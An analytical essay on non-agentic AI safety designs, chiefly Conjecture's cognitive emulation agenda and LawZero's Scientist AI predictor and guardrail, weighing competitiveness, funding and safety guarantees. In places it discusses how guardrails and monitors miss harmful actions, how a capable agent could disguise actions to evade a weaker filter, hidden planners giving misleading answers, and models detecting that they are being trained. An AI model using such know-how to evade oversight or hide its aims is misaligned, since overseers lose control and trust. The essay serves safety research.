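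### Dropping the demand for a low tax

A former Conjecture intern explained the strategy behind cognitive emulation in an account first written at the company in the summer of 2023. The author tried to describe Conjecture's thinking in a way the company would recognise, but did not agree with all of it. According to the account, most people who design safety agendas avoid raising the alignment tax, "else no labs would listen to them". Cognitive emulation drops this constraint. It assumes that its developers control how advanced AI is built and that somebody can stop others from building competitive but unsafe AI.

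This is the clearest available statement that the competitiveness requirement rules out some research agendas before anyone tries them. Conjecture's staff commented on a draft and responded positively, so it is good evidence of how people at one company saw the field. It is weaker evidence about the field, because the former intern did not survey other researchers and may have overestimated how many of them considered the tax at all.

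The two assumptions change which costs matter. For example, checking an invoice might cost $5 with a clerk, $1 with a CoEm and 20 cents with a general model. If all three are legal, most companies will choose the general model, and the CoEm will fail because it costs five times as much. If a law forbids the general model and the authorities can enforce it, the CoEm competes only with the clerk, at a fifth of the cost. Its developers then need to beat human labour, which is far easier than beating the best AI anyone could build.

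The technical agenda therefore depended on politics. Conjecture favoured putting the most advanced AI development into a single international project, and its staff spent a lot of time talking to politicians and the press. According to the former intern, they wanted people to stop treating ever larger uninterpretable models as the normal way to build AI. The intern lists only two other agendas with similar assumptions, one of them the Open Agency Architecture.

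A developer could also adopt part of the agenda. The former intern says a system becomes more bounded whenever its developers use a smaller language model or move more of its reasoning into written steps that people can verify. Developers could then adjust the tax, and a bank could accept a higher tax for payments than for advertising. But a partly bounded system still contains a large model that nobody understands, so it is hard to say how much safety a developer would gain by accepting half the tax.

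### Would rivals win anyway?

A reader of the former intern's account doubted that a CoEm could match a pure black box, and worried that a few developers would keep building black boxes even if most switched. The author answered that the agenda assumes enforcement against those developers. This answer is consistent, but it makes the agenda depend entirely on enforcement. If enforcement is only partial, a developer who breaks the rules gains a larger advantage over CoEms than over a safety method that barely reduces competitiveness.

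Commenters on the original proposal had a similar exchange about timing. One thought anyone trying to build a competitive system from scratch, even one five years behind the best, should have started much earlier. Another pointed to the race to sequence the human genome, in which a second project started nearly seven years after the first, used a different technology and finished at about the same time. But the second project caught up because its method was faster, whereas Conjecture said its own method would be slower.

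Cognitive emulation could still become competitive if understanding a system eventually made it easier to improve. Leahy and Alfour describe how ordinary software that nobody understands becomes so tangled that engineers can hardly change it, which gives companies a commercial reason to keep their programs simple. They concede that AI is different, because developers can make a model more capable by adding data and computing power without understanding it any better. As long as that continues, companies have no commercial reason to stop building black boxes.

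A successful CoEm might also have caused problems. *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* argues that a working model with a new architecture would encourage other developers to copy it, perhaps without its safety properties or the same caution. CoEms would then be subject to the same market pressure that drives the race with existing methods. This worry and the previous one are unlikely to both hold, since developers would have little reason to copy a design that performed badly. The worry is most plausible for individual components, such as a better way to divide a task, because a rival could combine them with a much larger model.

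### Was it the right project for a small company?

Another commenter on the proposal thought that a small organisation does the most good by making components that others can add to their own systems, as Conjecture had done with its earlier interpretability work. To this commenter, cognitive emulation seemed unconnected to anyone else's research, so it would matter only if Conjecture was extraordinarily successful. Somebody replied that nobody knows how to do alignment, so a very different approach is worth trying if it isn't obviously bad. They added that projects that will probably fail but might succeed spectacularly tend to be neglected.

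Both arguments are reasonable, and Conjecture's own history supports the first. In 2022 its researchers published early work on sparse autoencoders, a method for identifying what the activity inside a network represents. Several larger laboratories later developed the method further. But cognitive emulation was not entirely isolated. As the former intern noted, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic were also trying to make models reason in steps that people can check, though without giving up large models.

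Conjecture withheld most of the technical details, arguing that other developers were racing to build powerful AI. This made it harder for others to build on the proposal. Three readers responded with a long list of questions, including what the building blocks were and whether the plan would work without ambitious global coordination. Two anonymous critics of the company wrote in 2023 that the agenda looked extremely difficult and that too little was public for anyone to evaluate it. They suggested that Conjecture show the details to a few trusted researchers.

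Secrecy makes sense for a discovery that would help careless rivals, but it is an odd choice for a method that Conjecture itself expected to be slower. Perhaps some parts of the method would have helped other developers even if the whole was uncompetitive. Either way, secrecy left outside researchers with almost nothing to test, even if they were willing to accept a large alignment tax. Competition therefore hurt the agenda in a different way from the one the former intern described.

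### How safe is a human-level system?

Conjecture argued that people have a lot of experience building beneficial and fairly safe systems, such as companies and legal institutions, out of human-level parts. Wei Dai objected that people do not know how to do this, because if they did, the leaders of powerful companies would not be racing to build dangerous AI, and even organisations devoted to AI safety would behave more safely.

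The proposal had anticipated part of this objection. Conjecture thought that people know more about when human reasoning works tolerably well and how badly it can fail, not that it is inherently safe. The proposal also said that malicious or negligent users could still do great harm. Conjecture later described the benefit as replacing the risk that AI has the wrong aims with the risk that people misuse it. This would be progress, but Dai's example concerns people who already misuse powerful technology under competitive pressure, and a limited system does little to stop them.

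Familiarity also has limits as a source of safety. An honest but mistaken clerk can do only so much damage in a day, but a company could run 10,000 copies of a CoEm at many times human speed, all with the same mistake. Each copy might reason like a person, but no society has had to deal with such a workforce. The developer would need to limit the copies' speed and number as well as their ability, and each limit would make the system less competitive.

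The three readers also raised the problem of predicting what a system will become. Someone who completely understood the brain of a two-year-old would know what the child could do, but might have little idea what the same person could do at thirty. A CoEm that stays as its developers made it avoids this problem. One that keeps adding programs to its own library, as Voyager does, has a milder version of it, because later programs can build on earlier ones.

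### Conjecture from 2022 to 2026

Conjecture announced its launch in April 2022. Its investors included former GitHub chief executive Nat Friedman, Stripe founders Patrick and John Collison, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. According to the anonymous critics, the company raised about $10 million that year, then later tried to raise money from investors in the effective altruism movement and largely failed. They also reported that many of its interpretability researchers left after it turned to cognitive emulation.

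The company also tried to earn money. In early 2023 it released Verbalize, a program that turns speech into text. The critics estimated that about a third of the staff worked on products. They thought Verbalize was easy to use but no more powerful than free alternatives.

By February 2024 Conjecture had 20 people and, in Leahy's words, was "all in on CoEm". Leahy described a technological breakthrough and said the company was already working with its first business customers. He also argued that businesses wanted to buy cognitive emulation because they need a system that carries out instructions reliably. If he was right, the agenda needed no international enforcement, at least for routine office work. His argument may not hold for research or military planning, where a customer will accept some unreliability to get a more capable system.

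Ten months later, Leahy and Alfour placed cognitive emulation last in a five-phase plan. The earlier phases covered basic infrastructure, a programming language for AI, ways to combine many simple programs, and ways to teach a model new abilities under close control. Conjecture had opened a platform, tactics.dev, where developers could write small AI programs and try an early version of the language, called CTAC. Leahy and Alfour said the company had done a fair amount of work on the last two phases, but they presented cognitive emulation itself as speculation about where the plan might lead.

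The plan also assumed the world would choose not to go straight to superintelligence, so the condition in the former intern's account was now part of the company's published strategy. Leahy and Alfour pointed readers to *A Narrow Path* for the policies needed to meet that condition.

In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down. He became US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for governments to prevent the development of superintelligence. The cognitive emulation agenda had depended on governments doing this.

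### Cost, evidence and money

Conjecture's closure is poor evidence that cognitive emulation was too uncompetitive to work. The 2023 proposal and introduction, the anniversary post and the roadmap never compare a CoEm with an ordinary model on the same task. The alignment tax could have been 20 percent for checking invoices and tenfold for designing drugs, or much worse for both. Christiano argued in 2017 that nobody can estimate such a tax in advance, but a company with working software and paying customers could have measured it for some tasks.

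The lack of evidence did more visible damage than the alignment tax. The anonymous critics advised donors not to give Conjecture more money until it improved, citing its research record, leadership and governance. They doubted that cognitive emulation was feasible, but did not reject it for having a high alignment tax. A different company with the same agenda and better published results might have persuaded them.

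Lack of money restricted the research directly. Leahy and Alfour wanted to train an "Empty Language Model", which would learn general patterns but no facts, so that developers could add the facts one at a time and watch what the model did with them. They wrote that this was too expensive, and the company studied ways to adjust existing models instead. At an assumed $200,000 per person per year, a staff of 20 would cost $10 million over two and a half years, not counting computing.

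Competition partly caused the shortage of money, though. Investors want products that sell, and the anonymous critics warned that a rival could copy any successful Conjecture product and run it on the best general model available. Conjecture would then have to train such a model itself or pay a competitor for one. The agenda assumed that the authorities would restrain those rivals, but Conjecture had to pay its staff without that protection. A public programme or a patient donor could have waited longer for the rules to change.

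## Scientist AI: from non-agentic predictor to guardrail to agent

Conjecture asked developers to accept a slower method, but Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning pioneer of modern machine learning, thinks safe AI may not have to be slower or weaker. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build what he calls Scientist AI, a system trained to judge what is probably true rather than to please or imitate people.

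Bengio originally emphasised a system that would answer questions and have no goals. Critics objected, as they had to earlier oracles, that people want agents. In response, he has changed the proposal considerably. He now presents the predictor as a check on other companies' agents, argues that his training method could be as cheap as the usual one and produce an equally capable system, and hopes to turn the predictor into an agent.

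### Proposing theories and judging them

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) describes the original design. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference system uses those theories to estimate how probable an answer is.

Suppose several patients on a hospital ward catch the same infection. The world model might assign probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent to three theories, which are contaminated water, an infected member of staff and coincidence. If moving the patients to another ward has a 90, 30 or 60 percent chance of stopping the infections under these respective theories, the weighted average is 66 percent. Using only the most probable theory would give 90 percent. Such overconfidence is especially dangerous when estimating whether an action could kill someone.

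In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the means a system has to act on the world). They want to increase intelligence while limiting the other two. This is close to Holden Karnofsky's idea of a tool, but Karnofsky mostly assumed that developers could leave the goals out, while Bengio's group has tried to work out how to train a system without it acquiring any.

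### Separating facts from claims

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design mathematically. The design's central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Given the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", it might return 5 percent. A language model also calculates probabilities, but for which word comes next in a text.

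The predictor is trained to approximate the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that someone with unlimited computing power would reach by starting with a very broad range of possible explanations and reweighting them to fit all the data. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if it approximates the posterior without regard to the effects of its answers. An honest predictor can still be wrong, because the data may be incomplete.

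Most of the data is human writing, and a system that learns to continue it may also learn to imitate human goals. To address this, LawZero labels every record as either a fact or a communication act. Direct measurements, outputs of computer programs and proven theorems count as facts. Nearly everything else counts as a communication act, a record that a particular person or organisation said something at a particular time and place. The Predictor would therefore learn that the Flat Earth Society claimed in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, without learning the claim itself as a fact.

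The Predictor treats the truth of a claim as a hidden variable that can help explain why people made it. If ten newspapers report a flood, the simplest explanation is usually that there was one. Explaining claims this way trains the Predictor to estimate facts even where it has few direct measurements. A second component, the Explainer, proposes further hidden statements. The Predictor estimates their probabilities, and the final answer averages over them. Users can read these statements to see what the answer depends on.

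This works only if facts tend to explain claims better than the alternatives, such as people copying each other's mistakes. Bengio and colleagues treat that as a premise that experiments must check. They also describe what the labelling process must achieve, but don't give a finished algorithm.

### Training without a stake in the outcome

Like an oracle, a system that only tries to be accurate may still have a reason to interfere with the world. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* compares such a system to a footballer who predicts a defeat and then plays badly to make it happen.

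LawZero's solution is a condition called consequence-invariance, which forbids rewarding the Predictor during training for what happens after somebody uses its answers. Training scores the Predictor against a fixed dataset. The Predictor can learn to forecast what its answers would cause, but training does not favour one result over another. If developers later observe the real results, they can add them to the data for a new training run.

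The mathematical version is based on swapping possible futures that were equally likely beforehand. If a fair coin will decide whether a company wins a contract, swapping the two outcomes should not affect training. A training process that favoured predictors whose answers helped the company win would fail this test.

Under this condition, developers have to give up some common and useful ways of improving a product. They can't use reinforcement learning that rewards a system for bringing about particular events. They also can't choose between versions of the Predictor by measuring their errors after release, as software companies routinely do when they give two versions of a product to different users and keep the more successful one.

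Critics also raise the familiar problem of self-fulfilling predictions. Suppose depositors stay calm if a bank's forecast chance of failure is below 20 percent, and the bank then has a 2 percent chance of failing. Any higher forecast starts a run that raises the chance to 90 percent. Published forecasts of 2 percent and 90 percent would then both be accurate.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the Predictor can calculate what would follow from publishing each number. The scaffold, which is ordinary code around the Predictor, then chooses among the accurate forecasts by written rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the one with the least risk of harm. If no forecast would be accurate once published, the scaffold can choose the one with the smallest error. Unlike Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle, this system describes the world in which people read its answer, which is usually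 the world they are asking about.

This is a good answer to the worry that the Predictor will secretly choose the future it prefers, though somebody still has to choose the rules. The choice is easy in the bank example, but a government and its opponents might want very different rules for election forecasts.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main safety result concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. The designers first name a harmful event, such as the system escaping human control. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind a safety filter would raise the risk of that event too far above the risk from a system that never answers. Training involves chance, so the same method could produce many different Predictors. The theorem states that

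probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

Before training, some share of the Predictors that are about equally far from the honest target is dangerous, and *R* is the largest such share at any distance. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share at any distance. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If *C* is a billion, the upper bound is 100%, so the theorem doesn't limit the risk.

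The proof takes only a few lines, so the argument depends on whether the two numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. For 100 users to be severely harmed, the Predictor might have to approve 100 dangerous replies to each of them. If each wrong approval had a 1 percent chance and all were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>.

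They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume independence. But the figure could be misleading, because errors in a neural network often have a common cause. If 1 percent of Predictors wrongly treated one kind of reassurance as harmless, and that mistake led to all 10,000 approvals, the dangerous share would be 1 percent. The argument is much stronger for harms that require many unrelated errors than for harms that a single error could cause.

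*C* should be small because training does not reward harm. This is plausible, but the features that training does reward could happen to correlate with danger. The whole safety case also depends on some conditions that are easy to overlook.

| Condition | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Dangerous Predictors are rare before training | One mistaken belief leads to thousands of unsafe answers |
| Training does not make them much more common | A feature that improves accuracy also happens to make harm more likely |
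| Training never rewards consequences | A company keeps the version whose answers worked out better after release |
| The data and starting assumptions are neutral | Someone selects data in order to steer the answers |
| A perfectly honest Predictor would be safe behind the filter | Many small risks, each acceptable, add up to a large one |

The theorem does not cover people misusing an honest Predictor, isolated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, agents built around the Predictor, or interactions between several Predictors. It also measures risk by the honest posterior, so it gives no protection against dangers the data do not reveal. LawZero writes in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that the result rests on assumptions and is "not an absolute guarantee".

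Nobody can calculate *C* or *R* in practice. Researchers could train many Predictors and look for dangerous ones among those with similar accuracy. If they found many, they would know that *R* is too large. Finding none would be some evidence that *R* is small, but not proof.

### Could the Predictor still have hidden goals?

An older problem, known as eliciting latent knowledge, is that a system's answers may not reflect what it has worked out internally. A network could contain a hidden planning process that gives accurate, well-explained answers to nearly every question and misleading ones to the few that affect its plans. Training for accuracy might then produce a system that only looks like an honest predictor.

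Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer's statements must contribute to the prediction, so a nice-sounding explanation that does not support its conclusion increases the training error. A hidden planner would have to reveal its plans in these statements or make a coordinated series of bad predictions, and they argue that training is very unlikely to produce such a series. They admit that a network might hold knowledge it cannot put into words. In a talk called *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that the system may withhold knowledge but will not lie when it expresses high confidence.

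The reply depends on training penalizing bad predictions. If a planner had to mislead people about thousands of ordinary subjects, training would probably remove it. If it had to be wrong about only a few rare situations, its average error might barely increase. The paper therefore requires training to give substantial weight to questions about harm, which should help with the kinds of harm the designers have thought of.

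### A guardrail for other companies' agents

In an interview with Rob Wiblin for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, recorded on 16 April 2026, Bengio conceded that his communication of the idea "could have been better". He had focused on showing that developers could build predictors without hidden goals, while the world was demanding and building agents. For the short term, he proposed using the Predictor as a guardrail, a separate system that estimates whether an agent's proposed action would cause harm and blocks it if the risk is too high. Estimating harm requires no agency, even when the action comes from an untrusted agent.

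For example, an agent might propose installing a software patch. The guardrail would estimate the chance that the patch causes a serious failure, and the agent could install it only if that chance was below a set limit. LawZero would use a similar check on the Predictor's answers. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55 percent, but it also estimates a 30 percent chance that giving this answer would lead to serious harm. The scaffold therefore returns no prediction.

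A guardrail also makes mistakes. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, and the guardrail blocks 95 percent of the harmful actions and 1 percent of the harmless ones.

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful actions | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 9,990 harmless actions | about 100 | about 9,890 |

The guardrail stops 9 or 10 of the harmful actions but also blocks 100 harmless ones, so only about one in twelve blocked actions is harmful. If a person needs five minutes to review each blocked action, the reviews take about nine hours. A bank might gladly accept that work to avoid ten fraudulent transfers, but a firm that uses agents to tidy up old files might switch the guardrail off.

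False alarms are a bigger problem in long tasks. If an agent needs 500 harmless actions to finish a job and each has an independent 1 percent chance of triggering a false alarm, fewer than one job in a hundred will finish uninterrupted. With a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, about 95 percent will. A guardrail for agents that work alone for days therefore has to be extremely accurate about harmless actions as well as harmful ones.

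The 5 percent of harmful actions that get through also matter more if an agent can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of success, an agent that makes 14 attempts has about a 51 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Operators can avoid this by stopping the agent after the first serious attempt, but then some false alarms will stop entire jobs.

The guardrail is still much easier for competing companies to accept than the original oracle, because they can keep their agents. Many already run monitors to check those agents, and these monitors also produce false alarms, so the only added burden is whatever LawZero's guardrail imposes beyond them. If the guardrail were more accurate than the existing monitors at the same price, a company would have selfish reasons to buy it.

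*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) raises a more basic objection by proving limits on what a filter can do when the system it protects is more powerful than the filter. For instance, someone might disguise a harmful request as a puzzle that the agent can solve but the filter cannot. A Scientist AI weaker than the agent therefore could not reliably block all harmful prompts. If it were as capable as the agent and cost about as much to run, it is unclear why anyone would still use the untrusted agent.

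The proof is about blocking every harmful prompt, but a guardrail that misses some can still be worth having. LawZero's guardrail can also check the agent's next action, which may be clearer than the prompt. But a very capable agent could disguise its actions too, for example in a long computer program. The guardrail is therefore safest when it is at least as capable as the agent, so LawZero can't stay far behind the companies whose agents it wants to check. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining the Predictor with other, partly independent controls. These would reduce the damage when the Predictor misses something, but would require another layer of checks.

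Bengio thinks that eventually nobody should keep the untrusted agent. He sees the guardrail as a first step towards an agent built from the Predictor itself.

### A different way to train the same kind of model

Bengio's second answer to the demand for agents is that developers could adopt his method without starting again. According to Wiblin's summary, Scientist AI could reuse almost all the data and techniques behind models such as Claude and ChatGPT, and need not cost more. Bengio says in the 80,000 Hours transcript that only the training objective and the way the data is processed have to change. He also thinks the result might be more capable, because training would focus on what is true rather than on what people would say or like.

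So far, this is only an argument that Scientist AI could meet the competitiveness requirement. Labelling the data could be a large job, since frontier models learn from trillions of words. Answering questions could also take more compute. If the Explainer proposed 20 explanations with five statements each, the Predictor would have to evaluate 100 statements to answer one question. A guardrail also has to estimate the harm both with and without the proposed action.

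Developers may not be able to reuse their trained models. Bengio and colleagues specify that the Predictor should not start from an existing language model, which has already learned to imitate people. They do suggest adapting existing models as an experiment, to test whether the method makes them safer or more accurate. A full version would still need the most expensive part of its training done from scratch.

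The claim about capability is also uncertain. LawZero says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, because the same honesty supports both. But customers also want working programs and finished projects, and the Predictor's training excludes much of the reinforcement learning that made recent models good at producing them. The Predictor could learn from records of such work, but not from being rewarded when its own actions succeed in the real world.

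Wiblin asked Bengio why companies were not spending more on the method if it could produce more capable models. Bengio did not think they really understood what he was doing, and said this was partly his fault because he had not yet published the mathematics. He also said that the leading companies were so worried about short-term survival that they focused entirely on small changes to their existing methods. They had the money to try another approach, but it would also take people, code and attention.

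Wiblin suggested that a leading company might fall behind its main rival if it moved 20 percent of its staff to Scientist AI and the project failed. That risk could deter a company from trying the method even if the finished system would have no alignment tax. Wiblin thought a company that was already losing might be more willing to take the risk, and Bengio called this plausible, but neither named such a company.

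LawZero released the theory paper in July 2026, so the excuse that the mathematics was unpublished no longer applies, but the pressure to make small, quick improvements remains.

### An agent built from questions

Bengio's third answer is that an honest predictor can be turned into an agent. In the Wiblin interview, he explained that one can ask the predictor how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. Asking this about every available action provides a way to choose among them.

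Suppose the user wants more free space on a company's server, and the safety goal is to keep every file that anybody still needs.

| Action | Chance of freeing enough space | Chance of doing so without losing a needed file |
|---|---|---|
| Delete old backups | 95% | 60% |
| Compress the logs | 85% | 84% |
| Move files to another server | 80% | 75% |

An agent that considered only disk space would delete the backups, while one that used the second question would compress the logs. Compressing the logs is ten percentage points less likely to achieve the user's goal but carries much less risk, and the user can see this tradeoff.

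A real agent would have many more actions to compare. Even 50 possible actions at each of four steps produce more than six million plans. Bengio told Wiblin that LawZero could modify the Predictor's training to produce an agent, and that the same kind of mathematics would show the agent was safe. He had only recently started working on this. The July paper's guarantee does not cover agents, and LawZero describes them as current research, so the option that best fits market demand has the least published support.

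*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post by a sceptical reader, argues that the proposal neglects the consequences of success. The post expects Scientist AI to run into the same alignment failures as agentic AI. This objection is more pressing when Scientist AI is extended to agents, because a system that searches for the highest-scoring action may find one that the Predictor has mistakenly scored too high. Suppose one in every 10,000 actions is harmful but gets an excellent score from the Predictor. A guardrail that checks a few hundred ordinary actions will probably not encounter one. An agent that compares 10,000 random actions has about a 63 percent chance of finding one, and may then choose it because of its high score.

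The definition of harm has the same weakness. Bengio and colleagues write that defining harm well enough to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They can avoid this difficulty for the Predictor because nothing in its training searches for gaps in the definition. But an agent that pursues a user's goal while avoiding defined harms does search for them, even if no one intended it to.

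LawZero replies that all the agency would be in scaffold code that people can read and audit, and that the Predictor would check each action. The agent would have no hidden aims, and developers could tell it to do nothing when the Predictor was uncertain. This is an advantage over an agent whose goals nobody can inspect. But reading code that chooses the highest-scoring action does not reveal what that action will be. Until LawZero publishes the extended mathematics, it is reasonable to think that adding agency makes the system less safe, though nobody can say by how much.

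Bengio also accepts that somebody could remove the guardrail or tell a Scientist AI to preserve itself. He now thinks a small group using AI to seize power may be more likely than an accidental loss of control, partly because he sees a technical way to prevent such a loss. He therefore wants countries to agree to develop advanced AI safely, not to use it to dominate others, and to share its benefits. Like Conjecture's, his technical proposal needs political support, although his guardrail could be useful before any treaty exists.

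### Money, results and the risk of arriving too late

LawZero began with about US$30 million from donors. Hemmadi (2025), in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*, reports that it had raised more than US$35 million by August 2025, including a grant from the Gates Foundation. The total was still about US$35 million in April 2026, when Bengio hoped to reach hundreds of millions with government help. He expected a true frontier-scale model to cost billions.

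Much more funding followed in 2026. LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources in July. On 16 September, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million (a little over US$200 million), though some headlines left out the "up to" in LawZero's release. Riehl (2026) reported in *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that the money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada.

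If a frontier-scale model costs US$3 billion, LawZero's first US$35 million would have covered a little over 1 percent of it, and the full public commitment would cover about 7 percent. The full commitment is enough for serious experiments and perhaps a good guardrail, but not for a general model that could compete with those of the largest companies. It also gives LawZero time to do research without first finding customers, which Conjecture didn't have. LawZero chose to be a non-profit partly to protect itself from market and government pressure, but it will now have to manage government pressure while two governments supply most of its money.

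In November 2026, LawZero's research page listed theoretical work and one set of experiments, but no results from a Scientist AI prototype. The experiments used existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models identified it easily, often with perfect accuracy. Because developers use one of these disturbances during training, a model might be able to detect that it is being trained. The experiments are relevant to the risk that models behave well only when observed, but they do not test whether Scientist AI works.

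LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with the guardrail, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* The most useful early result would be a comparison between the guardrail and the monitors that companies already use, on the same actions and with the same number of false alarms. It would show whether the guardrail catches more harm, which nobody has yet measured.

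Wiblin raised the worry that Scientist AI may come too late. Frontier systems are improving quickly, and matching them is very expensive, so it may lack date competitiveness even if the theory is right. Bengio offered no assurance that it would be ready in time. He answered that even a 1 percent chance of everyone dying is unacceptable and that he saw no better path. Because nobody knows what will work, he said, it would be foolish to put all the money into the companies' approach of patching their existing systems and watching them with monitors that nobody fully trusts.

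His argument convincingly supports funding LawZero at its present size, because the organization's entire public grant is small compared with the cost of one frontier-scale model. It is less useful for deciding whether to spend billions, because supporters of other neglected proposals could make the same appeal to high stakes and uncertainty. That decision should depend on how well the first guardrail performs.

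Companies may not wait for the result. Bengio's most urgent request was that they stop using untrusted AI to design the next generation of AI. Wiblin thought they would most likely automate their research anyway, ask the AI to monitor itself and feel reassured when it reported no problems. A guardrail from an independent organisation would be most valuable at that point, but only if it was ready and capable enough to check their work.

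## How far the competitiveness requirement explains the neglect

Critics told the designers of nearly every non-agentic system that a rival's agents would beat it. The table compares what the critics thought each design lacked, how its proponents answered and what happened afterwards.

| Design | What critics thought it lacked | Proponents' main answer | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Performance, because people must act on every answer | It could still do a few important jobs | Small experiments; later designs reused the idea of a system that only predicts |
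| Tool AI | Performance, because people slow it down | Security measures could stop people from launching agents | The leading companies turned to agents |
| Microscope AI | Performance, because it only informs people | A few valuable decisions may be enough | A small study taught AlphaZero's ideas to four grandmasters |
| STEM AI | Performance outside science | The scientific gains may be enough | General models produced the main mathematical results of 2026 |
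| Predictive models | Performance above the best human level | Developers could use the same models as everyone else | The industry's move to reinforcement learning made the method costly |
| AI services | Performance and cost, because many tasks are hard to divide | Services would lose nothing | Developers built general models and ran them in many copies |
| Cognitive emulation | Performance, cost and date | Governments could restrain rivals | Conjecture wound down in 2026 |
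| Scientist AI | Performance and date | It need not cost more, could check agents and could become one | Two governments funded it; the first products are due in 2027 |

Critics raised the performance objection against all eight designs. It is the easiest objection to make because it applies to any method that leaves the action to people. Critics need to know more about a method before they can say what it will cost or when it will be ready. They raised the question of timing mainly for cognitive emulation and Scientist AI, which organisations were actually trying to build.

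### Five kinds of answer

Proponents answered the demand for competitiveness in five ways. They denied that non-agentic systems would be less competitive, offered them as components of other systems, reserved them for one decisive job, accepted the disadvantage and relied on coordination, or added agency back. Many proponents combined several answers, and Bengio has used four. The answers differ in how much they preserve the original safety argument that a system without goals has no reason to deceive or resist people, and that people decide what to do with its output.

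That argument still holds if giving up agency does not make a system less competitive. Some safety methods have also improved products. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) note in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that reinforcement learning from human feedback began as a safety technique but also made AI systems more helpful. The discussion of *The case for a negative alignment tax* offers training on large synthetic datasets that show correct human values as another plausible case. But both methods can improve an agent as easily as an oracle. A developer who gives up agency loses something that customers pay for, so a non-agentic design has to be better in other ways to make up for it.

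Proponents of non-agentic AI can also use a broader definition to deny that their approach is less competitive. Drexler counted any stable agent with a bounded task as a service, so services are nearly as competitive as agents, because many of them are agents. The safety argument then depends on how reliably these agents stay within their bounds.

A predictor may be as safe inside a larger system as it was alone, but that system also includes an agent that may have goals of its own. With LawZero's guardrail, the argument for safety therefore depends on an estimate of how many harmful actions will get through, and no longer on the claim that nothing in the system wants to deceive anyone. The system may still be much safer than an agent without a guardrail.

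The case for non-agentic AI is much stronger if the system is reserved for one decisive job. *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed* mentions an oracle as a possible intermediate step that could help with alignment research before developers attempt something more ambitious. People would have time to check its answers, and it wouldn't need to be able to run a company. The plan works only if the oracle is ready before agents can do the same research. Its developer must also pay for a very capable system that brings in little money from other work.

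Accepting a competitive disadvantage leaves the design unchanged. Conjecture's systems would have been equally safe whether a treaty succeeded or failed, but if it failed, hardly anyone would have used them. Adding agency back wins back customers but makes the system less safe, because a system that searches for the best action can also find actions that its predictor wrongly rates as safe. The only part of the original argument that still holds is that people can read the goal and the code that pursues it.

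The designs that best protect the safety argument have a small market or need political help, while those that recover the market put an agent back into the system. This suggests that competition changed what researchers proposed as well as how much work they did. Bengio is the clearest example because he added the guardrail and the agent in response to the demand for agents.

### Where the requirement narrowed research

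The competitiveness requirement is a view that researchers hold, but competition can discourage work on non-agentic AI even when nobody holds that view. A company that sells agents will mostly hire people to make agents safe, so a researcher there might think a slower design deserves study but never get the chance to study it.

There is direct evidence that the demand for competitiveness itself mattered. Christiano wrote in 2017 that his requirements narrowed the field considerably, and the former Conjecture intern thought most people who design safety agendas avoid a high alignment tax so that laboratories will listen. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo gave the expected victory of unified agents as a reason for technical researchers to concentrate on them. These statements show that some influential people reasoned this way, but they are too few to show how common this was.

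Even a programme for finding overlooked ideas favours competitive methods. *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* describes work at the company AE Studio to find and prototype good alignment ideas that others have missed. Its stated strategy is to look for "negative alignment taxes", meaning methods that improve both alignment and capabilities, so a proposal that makes a system safer but less capable starts at a disadvantage.

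The evidence about companies is more systematic. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about better use of human feedback and 19 about interpreting what happens inside models. Only two were about "safety by design", which covers alternatives to deep learning that might be fundamentally safer. Delaney and colleagues thought that such work was unlikely to make current or near-future systems more useful, and that the resulting systems might at first be less capable. They made a similar point about research on power-seeking, because some ways to prevent it would limit the goal-directed behaviour that much of AI's expected economic value depends on.

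The same count also includes evidence that the competitiveness requirement doesn't fully explain the neglect. The companies published only one paper on model organisms of misalignment, which are simple AI systems deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study them, and none on controlling untrusted AI systems. Studying a model organism doesn't make a company's products less competitive, so the requirement gives no reason to avoid it. Delaney and colleagues suggest that companies have little incentive to do this work because it does little for their reputation or products, and because evidence that their systems could become deceptive might lead to new regulation or legal liability.

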